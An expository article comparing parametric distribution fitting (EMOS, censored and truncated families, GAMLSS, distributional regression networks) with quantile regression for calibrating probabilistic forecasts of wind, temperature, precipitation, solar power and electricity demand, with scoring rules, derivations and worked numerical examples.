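# Quantile regression versus parametric distribution fitting for calibrating probabilistic forecasts

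## What does it mean to calibrate a probabilistic forecast?

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity not yet observed, such as tomorrow's wind speed, the output of a solar plant at noon or next month's sales. It is more useful than a single number when the consequences of an error depend on its size and direction, but only if users can trust the probabilities. Often they cannot, so forecasters compare past forecasts with what happened and correct new forecasts accordingly. Meteorologists call this correction post-processing. They estimate it from past pairs of forecasts and observations, called the training sample.

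### A wind forecast with too little spread

Weather services express their uncertainty mostly through ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of the same quantity made by running a model several times with small changes to the starting conditions or the model itself. Baran and Lerch (2015), in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, studied a 50-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that predicted daily maximum wind speed one day ahead at 228 German stations. The measured wind speed fell between the lowest and highest of the 50 forecasts in only 43.40% of the 83,220 cases from May 2010 to April 2011.

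If the members and the observation were 51 independent draws from one distribution, the observation would be equally likely to take any of the 51 places when they are sorted. Only the first and last places lie outside the range of the members, so the range should contain the observation in 49 cases out of 51, or 96.08%. The observation should therefore have fallen outside the range about one time in 25, but it did so more than half the time.

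Other ensembles had the same fault. Baran and Lerch found that the range of an 11-member Hungarian ensemble contained the observation in 61.21% of cases, against an expected 83.33%. For an eight-member ensemble from the University of Washington, the figures were 45.24% and 77.78%. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that the fault persisted in wind forecasts for more than 9,000 stations worldwide from the second half of 2025. Both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its newer AI-based one were strongly underdispersive, meaning that their members lay too close together. The fault shrank at longer lead times, where the members spread further apart.

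The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a forecast, $F$, gives for each value $y$ the probability $F(y)$ that the outcome will be at or below $y$. The quantile at level $\tau$, written $q_\tau$, is the value that the outcome falls below with probability $\tau$ (formally, the smallest $y$ for which $F(y) \geq \tau$). If a forecast gives a 90% probability that the wind will stay below 12 metres per second, then 12 metres per second is its quantile at level 0.9, or 90th percentile. The CDF of a 50-member ensemble is a step function that rises by 1/50 at each member's value. In the German case this function was too steep, so its low quantiles tended to be too high and its high quantiles too low.

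### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many forecasts, the outcome should fall below the stated 90th percentile about nine times in ten, below the stated 20th percentile about twice in ten, and so on. Judging calibration therefore requires both forecasts and observations, whereas sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast distributions, depends only on the forecasts. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", an aim that later work on post-processing has largely adopted.

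A simulation in the same paper shows why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One can think of $\mu$ as the current state of the atmosphere. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues the true distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. The central 90% intervals of the ideal forecaster contained 90.0% of outcomes, and those of the climatological forecaster contained 90.7%, so coverage does not distinguish them. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65, so the ideal forecasts were much less uncertain.

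A rank histogram is the usual way to show an ensemble's calibration. It counts how often, over past cases, the observation falls in each position among the members sorted from lowest to highest. If the ensemble is calibrated, all positions are equally common and the histogram is flat, apart from chance variation. If the members lie too close together, the observation too often falls below or above all of them, and the histogram is U-shaped, as it was for the German wind forecasts. A hump in the middle suggests too much spread. A slope suggests bias, with the members tending to be too high when low ranks are the most common. For a forecast given as a smooth distribution, the counterpart is a histogram of the probability integral transform, which is the value of $F(y)$ at each observation.

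These shapes can mislead. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warned that an unreliable ensemble can still produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a version of his example, in which a forecaster picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The errors offset one another so well that the histogram looks flat. Conversely, an ensemble that runs too high on some days and too low on others can give a U shape even if its spread would be about right once the bias was removed.

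Coverage summarizes calibration in one number, the share of observations that fall inside a given prediction interval. For a calibrated forecast, the central 90% interval, which runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, should contain close to 90% of observations. The average width of the same intervals measures sharpness. Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, point out that coverage can look perfect when both ends of the interval are wrong in the same direction. If 8% of outcomes fall below the lower end and 2% above the upper end, instead of 5% each, coverage is still exactly 90%. They therefore check each quantile level separately by plotting the share of observations below each forecast quantile against its level. For a calibrated forecast, the points lie near the diagonal.

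### Scores for quantiles and for whole distributions

Histograms and coverage help to diagnose a fault, but ranking two methods takes a number that accounts for calibration and sharpness together. For a single quantile that number is the pinball loss. If the forecast quantile at level $\tau$ is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \geq q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

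The pinball loss is an absolute error with unequal weights. If the forecast 90th percentile $q$ is 12 metres per second, an outcome of 14 gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while an outcome of 10 gives a loss of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With these weights, the expected loss is smallest when $q$ is the true quantile, so quantile regression estimates quantiles by minimising this loss. At level 0.5 the two weights are equal and the loss is half the ordinary absolute error.

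*Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables* (Laio and Tamea, 2007) illustrates the asymmetry with an official who must choose the river level against which to protect a town. Each extra unit of protection costs $c$, and each unit by which the river exceeds the protected level costs a larger amount $l$. Expected expense is lowest at the quantile of level $1-c/l$. If $l$ is ten times $c$, the official should prepare for the 90th percentile. The expense is the pinball loss at that level, multiplied by a constant, plus a term that no forecast can change.

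For a whole distribution the standard measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\geq y\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{z\geq y\}$ is 0 below the outcome $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards, so it is the CDF of a perfect forecast. The CRPS integrates the squared difference between this step function and the forecast CDF. Lower scores are better. The CRPS has the same unit as the observation and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

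The CRPS, for which lower is better, favours a narrow forecast over a wide one only when the outcome falls close to the narrow forecast. Suppose one forecast puts all its probability on 5 and another is an ensemble with two members, 3 and 7. If the outcome is 5, the narrow forecast scores 0 and the wide one 1. If the outcome is 9, the narrow forecast scores 4 and the wide one 3. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.56, Hamill's forecaster 0.61 and the climatological forecaster 0.78, although all three had nearly flat histograms.

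The CRPS and the pinball loss are closely tied: the CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y-q_\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives a short proof for a forecast with density $f$ and a finite mean. Write $z$ for the quantile $q_\tau$, so that $\tau=F(z)$. Both branches of the pinball loss then fit into one expression, $(\mathbf{1}\{z\geq y\}-F(z))(z-y)$. Stepping through the levels $\tau$ is the same as stepping through the values $z$ with weight $f(z)$, because $d\tau=f(z)\,dz$. The right-hand side becomes

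$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 2\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{z\geq y\}-F(z)\bigr)\,f(z)\,(z-y)\,dz .$$

The factor multiplying $(z-y)$ is minus the derivative of $(\mathbf{1}\{z\geq y\}-F(z))^2$. Integration by parts moves the derivative onto $(z-y)$, where it becomes 1, and the boundary terms vanish, leaving the CRPS. The two-member ensemble confirms this, since with an outcome of 5 the pinball losses integrate to 0.5, half the CRPS of 1.

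This identity allows a fair comparison between a method that produces a smooth distribution and one that produces a list of quantiles. In practice the list is finite. Mayer and colleagues reduced every method's output to 51 evenly spaced quantiles before scoring it, even when the method gave a complete distribution.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the pinball loss are both proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that a score $S$ is proper if a forecaster who believes in the distribution $Q$ cannot expect a lower penalty by stating another distribution $P$. Formally, $S(Q,Q)\leq S(P,Q)$, where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected penalty for stating $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. The CRPS is strictly proper, so only the true distribution minimizes the expected penalty. The pinball loss at a single level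 is proper but not strictly proper, because many distributions can share, for example, the same 90th percentile.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so a claim that one method beats another should include the score used. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, noisy observations generally bias a score towards wider forecasts.

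A mean CRPS of 0.56 means little on its own, because some quantities are harder to forecast than others. Researchers therefore report a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast lowers the mean score relative to a reference:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{mean score of the forecast}}{\text{mean score of the reference}} .$$

The ideal forecaster's skill relative to the climatological one is 1 − 0.56/0.78, or about 28%. Zero means no improvement over the reference, and a negative value means the forecast is worse. Uncorrected ensembles can have negative skill. Kocsis and Baran used the 50 most recent wind measurements at each station as their reference, and both the physics-based and AI-based ensembles had a higher mean CRPS than this reference before post-processing. After post-processing, they were significantly better than the reference up to day 11.

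These numbers mean little if they are computed on the training sample. Fitting selects the correction that performs best on those cases, so its score there is too optimistic, and the more flexible the correction, the more it fits accidents that will not recur. A correction with as many free coefficients as training cases can often reproduce every past observation exactly and still be useless the next day. Kocsis and Baran fitted each correction on only the preceding 60 days and scored it on later dates, from 13 September to 30 November 2025. Mayer and colleagues trained on solar data from 2019 to 2022 and tested on data from 2023. They held back every fifth day of the training years to choose design settings for their neural networks, such as the number of neurons.

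### Two starting points and a choice

Post-processing can start from a point forecast or an ensemble. A point forecast does not indicate its own uncertainty, so this has to be estimated from past errors. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes early methods that assumed normally distributed errors and put an interval of the same width around every forecast. Gneiting and colleagues give an example that does not assume a shape for the error distribution. They forecast wind speed at a power site two hours ahead, using the latest measured speed as the point forecast and building a distribution around it from the method's 19 most recent errors. The 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the outcomes. The spread of the distribution depends only on recent errors, so it does not adjust to conditions in the coming hours.

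An ensemble provides more information because its spread can vary from one forecast to the next. Its members may agree closely on a settled day and disagree widely when a storm may or may not arrive. Even if the spread is far too narrow on average, it may still be larger on the less predictable days. Calibration should then preserve this variation while correcting the scale of the spread and removing any bias.

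From either starting point, the forecaster must decide how much to assume about the corrected distribution. Parametric fitting fixes its shape, for example a normal distribution truncated at zero for wind speed, and estimates the few parameters that set its centre and spread. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), the standard parametric method in meteorology, ties the centre and spread to the ensemble's mean and variance, and the version that Kocsis and Baran used has four coefficients to estimate. Quantile regression assumes no shape and estimates each quantile separately, with its own coefficients, by minimising the pinball loss at that level. Parametric fitting needs little training data but depends on a suitable choice of shape, while quantile regression has to estimate the shape from the data.

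## How does fitting a parametric distribution calibrate a forecast?

The simplest parametric fits use a normal distribution, which has only two parameters, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. These determine every quantile and interval, so calibration means finding a rule that turns each new ensemble into good values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

### Ensemble model output statistics

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed EMOS as an extension of linear regression. An ordinary regression of past observations on past forecasts corrects the bias but gives every new forecast the same spread. They kept the regression for the mean and let the variance depend on the ensemble variance $S^2$. For members $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the forecast is the normal distribution

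$$\mathcal{N}\bigl(a+b_1x_1+\dots+b_mx_m,\; c+dS^2\bigr).$$

Their ensemble had five members, each started from a different analysis of the atmosphere, so it made sense to weight them separately. The 50 perturbed members of the ECMWF ensemble are statistically interchangeable, and one weight on their mean $\bar{x}$ is enough. This gives the version with four coefficients that Kocsis and Baran used:

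$$\mu=a+b^2\bar{x},\qquad \sigma^2=c^2+d^2S^2 .$$

The squares keep the weight on the ensemble mean and both variance terms nonnegative. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the bias. The term $c^2$ is the uncertainty that remains even when all members forecast the same value, and $d$ sets how much the forecast spread depends on the ensemble spread.

As an invented example, suppose that fitting to a station's past temperature forecasts gives $a=2.3$, $b^2=0.9$, $c^2=1.75$ and $d^2=2.25$, and that today's ensemble has a mean of 12 °C and a variance of 1. Then $\mu=2.3+0.9\times 12=13.1$ and $\sigma^2=1.75+2.25\times 1=4$, so $\sigma=2$. The central 90% interval is $13.1\pm 1.645\times 2$, or 9.8 to 16.4 °C. A normal curve with the ensemble's own mean and variance would have given 10.4 to 13.6 °C. The probability of more than 15 °C rises from about 0.1% to 17%. If tomorrow's ensemble has the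 same mean but twice the standard deviation, $\sigma^2$ becomes $1.75+2.25\times 4=10.75$ and the interval becomes 7.7 to 18.5 °C. The correction shifts the centre and widens the spread, but the less predictable day still gets the wider forecast.

EMOS can also narrow a forecast. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five ensemble members for one day in May 2000 predicted sea-level pressures from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The range of five members is nominally a two-thirds interval, but the two-thirds interval from EMOS was narrower, from 1007.3 to 1011.9. The EMOS interval was shorter than the ensemble range in about 28% of the pressure forecasts. EMOS uses a constant variance when the ensemble spread carries no information about the errors. Here the estimated $d$ was zero to two decimals, because the ensemble variance had hardly tracked the squared errors over the preceding 40 days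 of data (the correlation was 0.11, against 0.33 over the half-year).

Gneiting and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients for each new forecast from the most recent 40 days. They had tried windows from 19 to 62 days. Errors fell sharply as the window lengthened to about 30 days. They rose gradually beyond 45 days, presumably because the model's biases change with the season.

### Choosing the family

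Temperature is distributed roughly symmetrically around its expected value, and most EMOS models for it use the normal distribution. Other quantities have limits that a normal distribution can't represent.

Wind speed cannot be negative, and its distribution has a longer tail on the right. *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed* (Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2010) adapted EMOS to wind speed by using a normal distribution truncated at zero. Truncation removes the part of the curve below zero and scales up the rest so that the total probability is again 1. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=2$, the normal distribution has 16% of its probability below zero. Truncation raises the mean to about 2.6, so $\mu$ is a location parameter rather than the mean. Log-normal and truncated generalized extreme value distributions are alternatives with heavier right tails.

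Rain and snow need a different distribution because the amount is often exactly zero, and a truncated distribution gives any single value, including zero, a probability of zero. Censoring solves this by moving all the probability below zero onto zero. A gamma distribution is right-skewed and starts at zero, so the forecaster first shifts it to the left, and the part that ends up below zero becomes the probability of a dry day. *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions* used 12 years of reforecasts (forecasts rerun for past dates with a current model) and found that this family approximates observed amounts well, given the ensemble. According to a conference abstract on the method, *Statistical Post-Processing of GEFS Ensemble Forecasts for Precipitation Accumulations* (2015), the family fits both when predictability is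 good and when it is poor. It can do so because a gamma distribution's skewness is twice the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, which makes it nearly symmetric when heavy rain is forecast with little uncertainty and strongly skewed when the forecast is very uncertain.

A solar plant's output can't fall below zero or exceed its capacity. Mayer and colleagues therefore divided each plant's output by its capacity and used a normal distribution censored at both ends, which places a probability of $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ on zero output and $\Phi((\mu-1)/\sigma)$ on full output, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. If $\mu=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.15$, the plant has a 25% chance of running at full capacity. The distribution did not match their data perfectly, because it placed some probability on zero output but the sample contained no zeros. They had excluded daytime readings of zero as signs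 of malfunction or maintenance.

In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) mention discrete distributions for cloud cover, which observers report in eighths of the sky, and a mixture of a gamma and a truncated normal distribution for visibility. Forecasters choose a distribution family partly from known features of the variable and partly by testing candidates on data.

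### Maximum likelihood or minimum CRPS

The coefficients still have to come from the training sample. The classical method is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients under which the past observations were most probable. This is the same as minimizing the average logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast density and $y$ the observation. Gneiting and colleagues proposed minimizing the average CRPS of the training forecasts instead. For a normal forecast the integral in the CRPS has an exact solution, which makes the search fast:

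$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. In the invented example, an observed 15 °C gives the corrected forecast a CRPS of 1.14 and the uncorrected normal curve 2.44. An observed 12 °C would have favoured the uncorrected curve, by 0.23 to 0.70. A numerical search looks for the four coefficients with the lowest average over all training cases.

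The logarithmic score rises faster than the CRPS as errors grow large. For a normal forecast with $\sigma=1$, an outcome three standard deviations from the centre has a CRPS of 2.4 and a logarithmic score of 5.4. At six, the CRPS is 5.4 and the logarithmic score is 18.9. A few extreme cases can therefore dominate a maximum likelihood fit, which lowers their scores by widening all the forecasts.

Gneiting and colleagues found this pattern for temperature. Intervals that should have contained 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% after maximum likelihood estimation, with an average width of 5.92 degrees, and 68.6% after minimum CRPS estimation, with an average width of 5.43 degrees. They judged minimum CRPS estimation clearly better, although it improved accuracy only slightly, lowering the mean CRPS from 1.615 to 1.606.

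Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, traced the disagreement to the normal distribution. They post-processed temperature forecasts for 11 sites in central Europe, 6 to 96 hours ahead, using both estimation methods and three distribution families. Besides the normal, they used the logistic, which is also symmetric but assigns more probability to large errors, and Student's t, which has an extra parameter for the weight of its tails.

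Gebetsberger and colleagues fitted normal distributions to forecasts 24 hours ahead at an Alpine site, using maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS, but neither method produced calibrated forecasts. The maximum likelihood forecasts were too wide, so the histogram of the probability integral transform had a hump in the middle. The minimum CRPS forecasts were narrower and better calibrated in the centre, but too many observations fell in their tails. With Student's t distributions instead, both methods gave almost the same forecasts and an almost flat histogram.

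If the distribution family and the regression equations are both correct, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation approach the same true coefficients as the training sample grows. A gap between their estimates that persists in a large sample is therefore a sign that the model is wrong. Here the temperature errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution allows, so no normal curve could fit both the extremes and the bulk of the cases. Maximum likelihood widened the whole curve to cover the extremes, while minimum CRPS fitted the bulk of the cases well but the extremes poorly.

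The logistic distribution removed most of the problem without adding a parameter. Across all sites and lead times, it had a lower CRPS than the normal distribution in 59% of the fits by minimum CRPS and 76% of those by maximum likelihood. Student's t beat the normal distribution in 80% and 86% of the fits, but its average score was only slightly better than the logistic's. At 18 hours ahead, its tails were somewhat too heavy, while the logistic forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated.

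A simulation with known coefficients supports this reading. Gebetsberger and colleagues drew 5,000 observations from logistic distributions and fitted both normal and logistic models to them, repeating this 1,000 times. With the logistic family, the median estimates from both estimation methods matched the true coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. With the normal family, the forecasts remained miscalibrated, and increasing the sample to as many as 50,000 cases only made this easier to see. It seems sensible to fit a model with both methods and, if the results differ noticeably, to look for a better family before choosing between the estimates.

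### A reply to the charge of rigidity

Critics of parametric fitting object that real forecast errors need not follow any standard distribution. EMOS also uses linear equations to relate the ensemble to the distribution's parameters, which leaves no obvious place for other useful information, such as forecast cloud cover. Statisticians have responded by using more flexible distributions and equations.

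Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005), in *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*, introduced GAMLSS as a general class of models, not specifically for weather. Each parameter $\theta_k$ of the chosen distribution gets its own equation,

$$g_k(\theta_k)=\beta_{0k}+\sum_j h_{jk}(x_j),$$

in which the $x_j$ are predictors and each $h_{jk}$ is a straight line or a smooth curve. The link function $g_k$ keeps the parameter in its permitted range. A logarithm, for instance, ensures that the spread is positive. The fit maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty for curves that bend too much. In *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R*, Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007) describe software with dozens of families of up to four parameters, which users can also truncate, censor or mix.

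One of these families is Johnson's SU distribution, which has separate parameters for location, scale, skewness and tail weight. In its original form it results from stretching a standard normal variable $Z$:

$$Y=\xi+\lambda\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{Z-\gamma}{\delta}\right).$$

The hyperbolic sine is nearly linear around zero and grows exponentially further out, so it leaves the middle of the normal curve almost unchanged and lengthens the tails. A smaller $\delta$ makes the tails heavier, and a nonzero $\gamma$ makes one tail longer than the other.

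*From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) tested GAMLSS with normal, Student's t and Johnson's SU distributions on day-ahead electricity demand in Germany, Poland and New England. For Germany, a normal distribution with constant spread and a single predictor, an improved point forecast of demand, had an average pinball loss of 505.6. Adding recent demand, temperature forecasts and the day of the week as predictors of the centre lowered the loss to 488.2, and using them for the spread as well lowered it to 484.6. With the same predictors, Student's t scored 484.7 and Johnson's SU 485.9. In New England, the more flexible shapes beat the normal by only about half a percent. Letting the shape parameters vary with the predictors did not help. Good predictors of the centre and spread therefore mattered far more than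 the distribution family for these data, though not for the Alpine temperatures.

The distributional regression network (DRN) of Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, loosens the equations further. A neural network receives the ensemble means and standard deviations of temperature, cloud cover, humidity and other variables, along with the station's position and altitude. It passes weighted sums of these through a layer of simple nonlinear units and outputs the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the mean CRPS, computed with the same formula as in EMOS. It also estimates a pair of numbers for each station, called an embedding, so a single network can learn from the data of all stations and still correct for local peculiarities.

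Rasp and Lerch forecast temperature two days ahead at about 500 German stations throughout 2016. They trained each method once on 2015 alone and once on 2007–2015. The table gives the mean CRPS.

| Method | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| EMOS, one fit for all stations | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EMOS, one fit per station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EMOS per station, with further predictors selected automatically | 0.85 | 0.80 |
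| Network without the nonlinear layer | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Full DRN | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Much of the improvement over the pooled EMOS fit comes from local information. The nonlinear layer adds to this improvement only when combined with the extra predictors, and it brought no gain when temperature forecasts were the only input. Training on nine years of data instead of one made almost no difference to simple EMOS but improved the DRN by about 5%. A network generally needs a larger training sample because it has many more weights to estimate.

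Correcting an underdispersive ensemble widens the forecasts, a side effect that Baran and Mihalina tried to reduce. They added a penalty proportional to the width of the central prediction interval to the CRPS used in training, hoping the network would place the centre of its forecasts more accurately. On temperature data from 122 European stations, the intervals became 8.2% to 12.5% narrower, mean CRPS did not worsen, and coverage fell only minimally. But the penalized loss is no longer proper. Even a forecaster who knew the true distribution could lower it by stating a slightly narrower one, so the penalty has to stay small.

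All the forecasts in the table except the raw ensemble are normal distributions, so Rasp and Lerch lowered the CRPS by a third without changing the distribution family. They also tried using no parametric family, and had a network predict the probability that the temperature would fall in each of a set of bins. In these initial experiments, it was no more skillful than the raw ensemble. They concluded that a parametric family is an advantage where it fits well, as it does for temperature, but described finding one for wind speed or precipitation as a substantial challenge. Mayer and colleagues call the need to choose a family a key drawback of the parametric approach.

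Even an elaborate network can only output distributions from the chosen family. The quantiles of a normal forecast are $q_\tau=\mu+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, so any two of them determine all the others. In the invented example, the 10th percentile is 10.5 °C and the 90th is 15.7 °C, so the 99th must be 17.8 °C, whatever the training sample shows about extreme heat. Johnson's SU distribution has two extra parameters, so two quantiles no longer determine the rest, but it always has a single peak. If a cold front will pass either well before noon or well after it, the midday temperature is likely to fall in one of two separate ranges and unlikely to fall between them, which no single-peaked family can represent.

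## How does quantile regression calibrate without a distribution family?

Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately by minimising the pinball loss. The expected loss is smallest at the true quantile whatever the distribution, so the method needs no distribution family.

### Why minimising the pinball loss gives a quantile

Suppose a forecaster has to name one value $q$ for an outcome with density $f$ and CDF $F$, and the penalty is the pinball loss at level $\tau$. The expected penalty is

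$$L(q)=\tau\int_q^{\infty}(y-q)\,f(y)\,dy+(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^{q}(q-y)\,f(y)\,dy .$$

The first term comes from outcomes above $q$ and the second from outcomes below it. If $q$ rises slightly, each outcome above it costs less, at a rate of $\tau$ per unit, and each outcome below it costs more, at a rate of $1-\tau$. Outcomes lie above $q$ with probability $1-F(q)$ and below it with probability $F(q)$, so

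$$L'(q)=-\tau\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)+(1-\tau)F(q)=F(q)-\tau .$$

The derivative is zero where $F(q)=\tau$, which is the quantile at level $\tau$. It is negative for smaller values of $q$ and positive for larger ones, so this quantile minimises the loss. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) gives the same derivation. If $F$ equals $\tau$ over a range of values, they all minimise the loss. The argument does not depend on the shape of $f$.

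In practice the forecaster does not know $F$, so they minimise the total loss over the training sample instead. For example, a forecaster might want the 75th percentile of the error from five past temperature forecasts, whose errors (observation minus forecast) were −3, −1, 0, 2 and 7 °C. Each error above the candidate value adds 0.75 to the loss per degree of difference, and each error below it adds 0.25 per degree. The table gives the total loss for three candidates.

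| Candidate | Error −3 | Error −1 | Error 0 | Error 2 | Error 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 7.50 |

The total changes at a constant rate between neighbouring errors. It falls by 0.75 per degree from 0 to 2 and rises by 0.25 per degree from 2 to 7, so it is lowest at 2, which is the estimate. If the next forecast is 12 °C, the estimated 75th percentile is 14 °C.

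A normal distribution fitted to the same errors has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.8, which puts its 75th percentile at $1+0.674\times3.8$, or about 3.6. The error of 7 accounts for much of the difference, because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. If that error had been 70, perhaps because of a faulty thermometer, the quantile estimate would still be 2, but the normal fit would give about 35. Koenker describes quantiles as local in this sense, since outcomes above the median can change without affecting it as long as they stay above it.

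This locality makes extreme quantiles hard to distinguish in a small sample. With five errors, minimising the pinball loss gives 7 at every level above 0.8, so the 90th and 99th percentiles coincide. The normal fit gives 5.9 and 9.9 for these percentiles because it assumes a shape for the distribution.

### Letting the forecast set the quantile

One simple post-processing method adds the same error quantile to every new forecast. In *PostForecasts.jl*, which describes their software for turning point forecasts into probabilistic ones, Lipiecki and Weron (2025) call this method historical simulation, its name in finance. They report that nearly 75% of banks still used it in 2005 to estimate possible losses. The method assumes that the error distribution is the same for every forecast. Quantile regression drops this assumption by letting the error quantile depend on the forecast.

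With a single point forecast $x$, the equation is

$$q_\tau(x)=\beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}\,x .$$

*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) used this version on 14,407 monthly series, mostly business and economic data. Historical simulation is the special case in which the weight $\beta_{1,\tau}$ is 1 at every level. In linear quantile regression with several predictors $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the quantile is an intercept plus a weighted sum, $\beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}x_1+\dots+\beta_{k,\tau}x_k$. The subscript $\tau$ indicates that the intercept and weights can differ from one level to the next.

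The forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss over the $n$ training cases. Ordinary least squares has an explicit solution, but the pinball loss has a corner at zero and no such formula exists. The problem is instead a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints. For each training case $i$, let $u_i$ be the amount by which the observation $y_i$ exceeds the fitted quantile, and $v_i$ the amount by which it falls short. The program is

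$$\min_{\beta,\,u,\,v}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\tau u_i+(1-\tau)v_i\bigr]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i=\beta_{0,\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{j,\tau}x_{ij}+u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\geq 0,\; v_i\geq 0 .$$

At the solution, $u_i$ and $v_i$ cannot both be positive. If they were, lowering both by the same amount would keep the equation true and reduce the sum by $\tau+(1-\tau)=1$ per unit. The sum therefore equals the total pinball loss. Standard software solves such programs quickly, and the forecaster runs a new one for each level.

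Calibration on the training sample follows almost automatically. Koenker shows that if $N$ of the $n$ observations lie strictly below the fitted quantile, and the equation has an intercept and $p$ coefficients in all, then

$$\frac{N}{n}\;\leq\;\tau\;\leq\;\frac{N+p}{n},$$

as long as no more than $p$ observations lie exactly on the fitted line or plane. With 100 training cases, two coefficients and a level of 0.9, either 88, 89 or 90 observations lie below the line. The bound allows more slack as the number of coefficients grows, and it covers only the cases used for fitting. On new cases, sampling error in the coefficients can move the share well away from 90%.

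### How the spread and skewness change

Suppose a forecaster has fitted three levels to past wind speed forecasts at one station, with the invented coefficients in this table.

| | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight on the forecast | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Quantile if the forecast is 4 m/s | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Quantile if the forecast is 12 m/s | 9.1 | 11.3 | 15.1 |

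For a forecast of 4 m/s, the central 80% interval is 2.8 m/s wide and extends 1.4 m/s either side of the median. For a forecast of 12 m/s, it is 6.0 m/s wide and extends 2.2 m/s below the median and 3.8 m/s above. No coefficient represents spread or skewness, but both vary with the forecast because the weights differ between quantile levels. If all three weights were 0.9, a stronger forecast would shift the whole distribution upwards without changing its shape.

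A normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are linear in the forecast is a restricted version of the same model. If the mean is $a+bx$ and the standard deviation $c+dx$, the quantiles are

$$q_\tau(x)=(a+c\,z_\tau)+(b+d\,z_\tau)\,x,\qquad z_\tau=\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Four numbers now determine the intercepts and weights at all levels. The median's weight has to be midway between the weights for levels 0.1 and 0.9, so it would be 1.0 instead of the 0.9 shown in the table. Quantile regression doesn't have this constraint, but it has to estimate two coefficients at each level, which makes 198 numbers for 99 levels.

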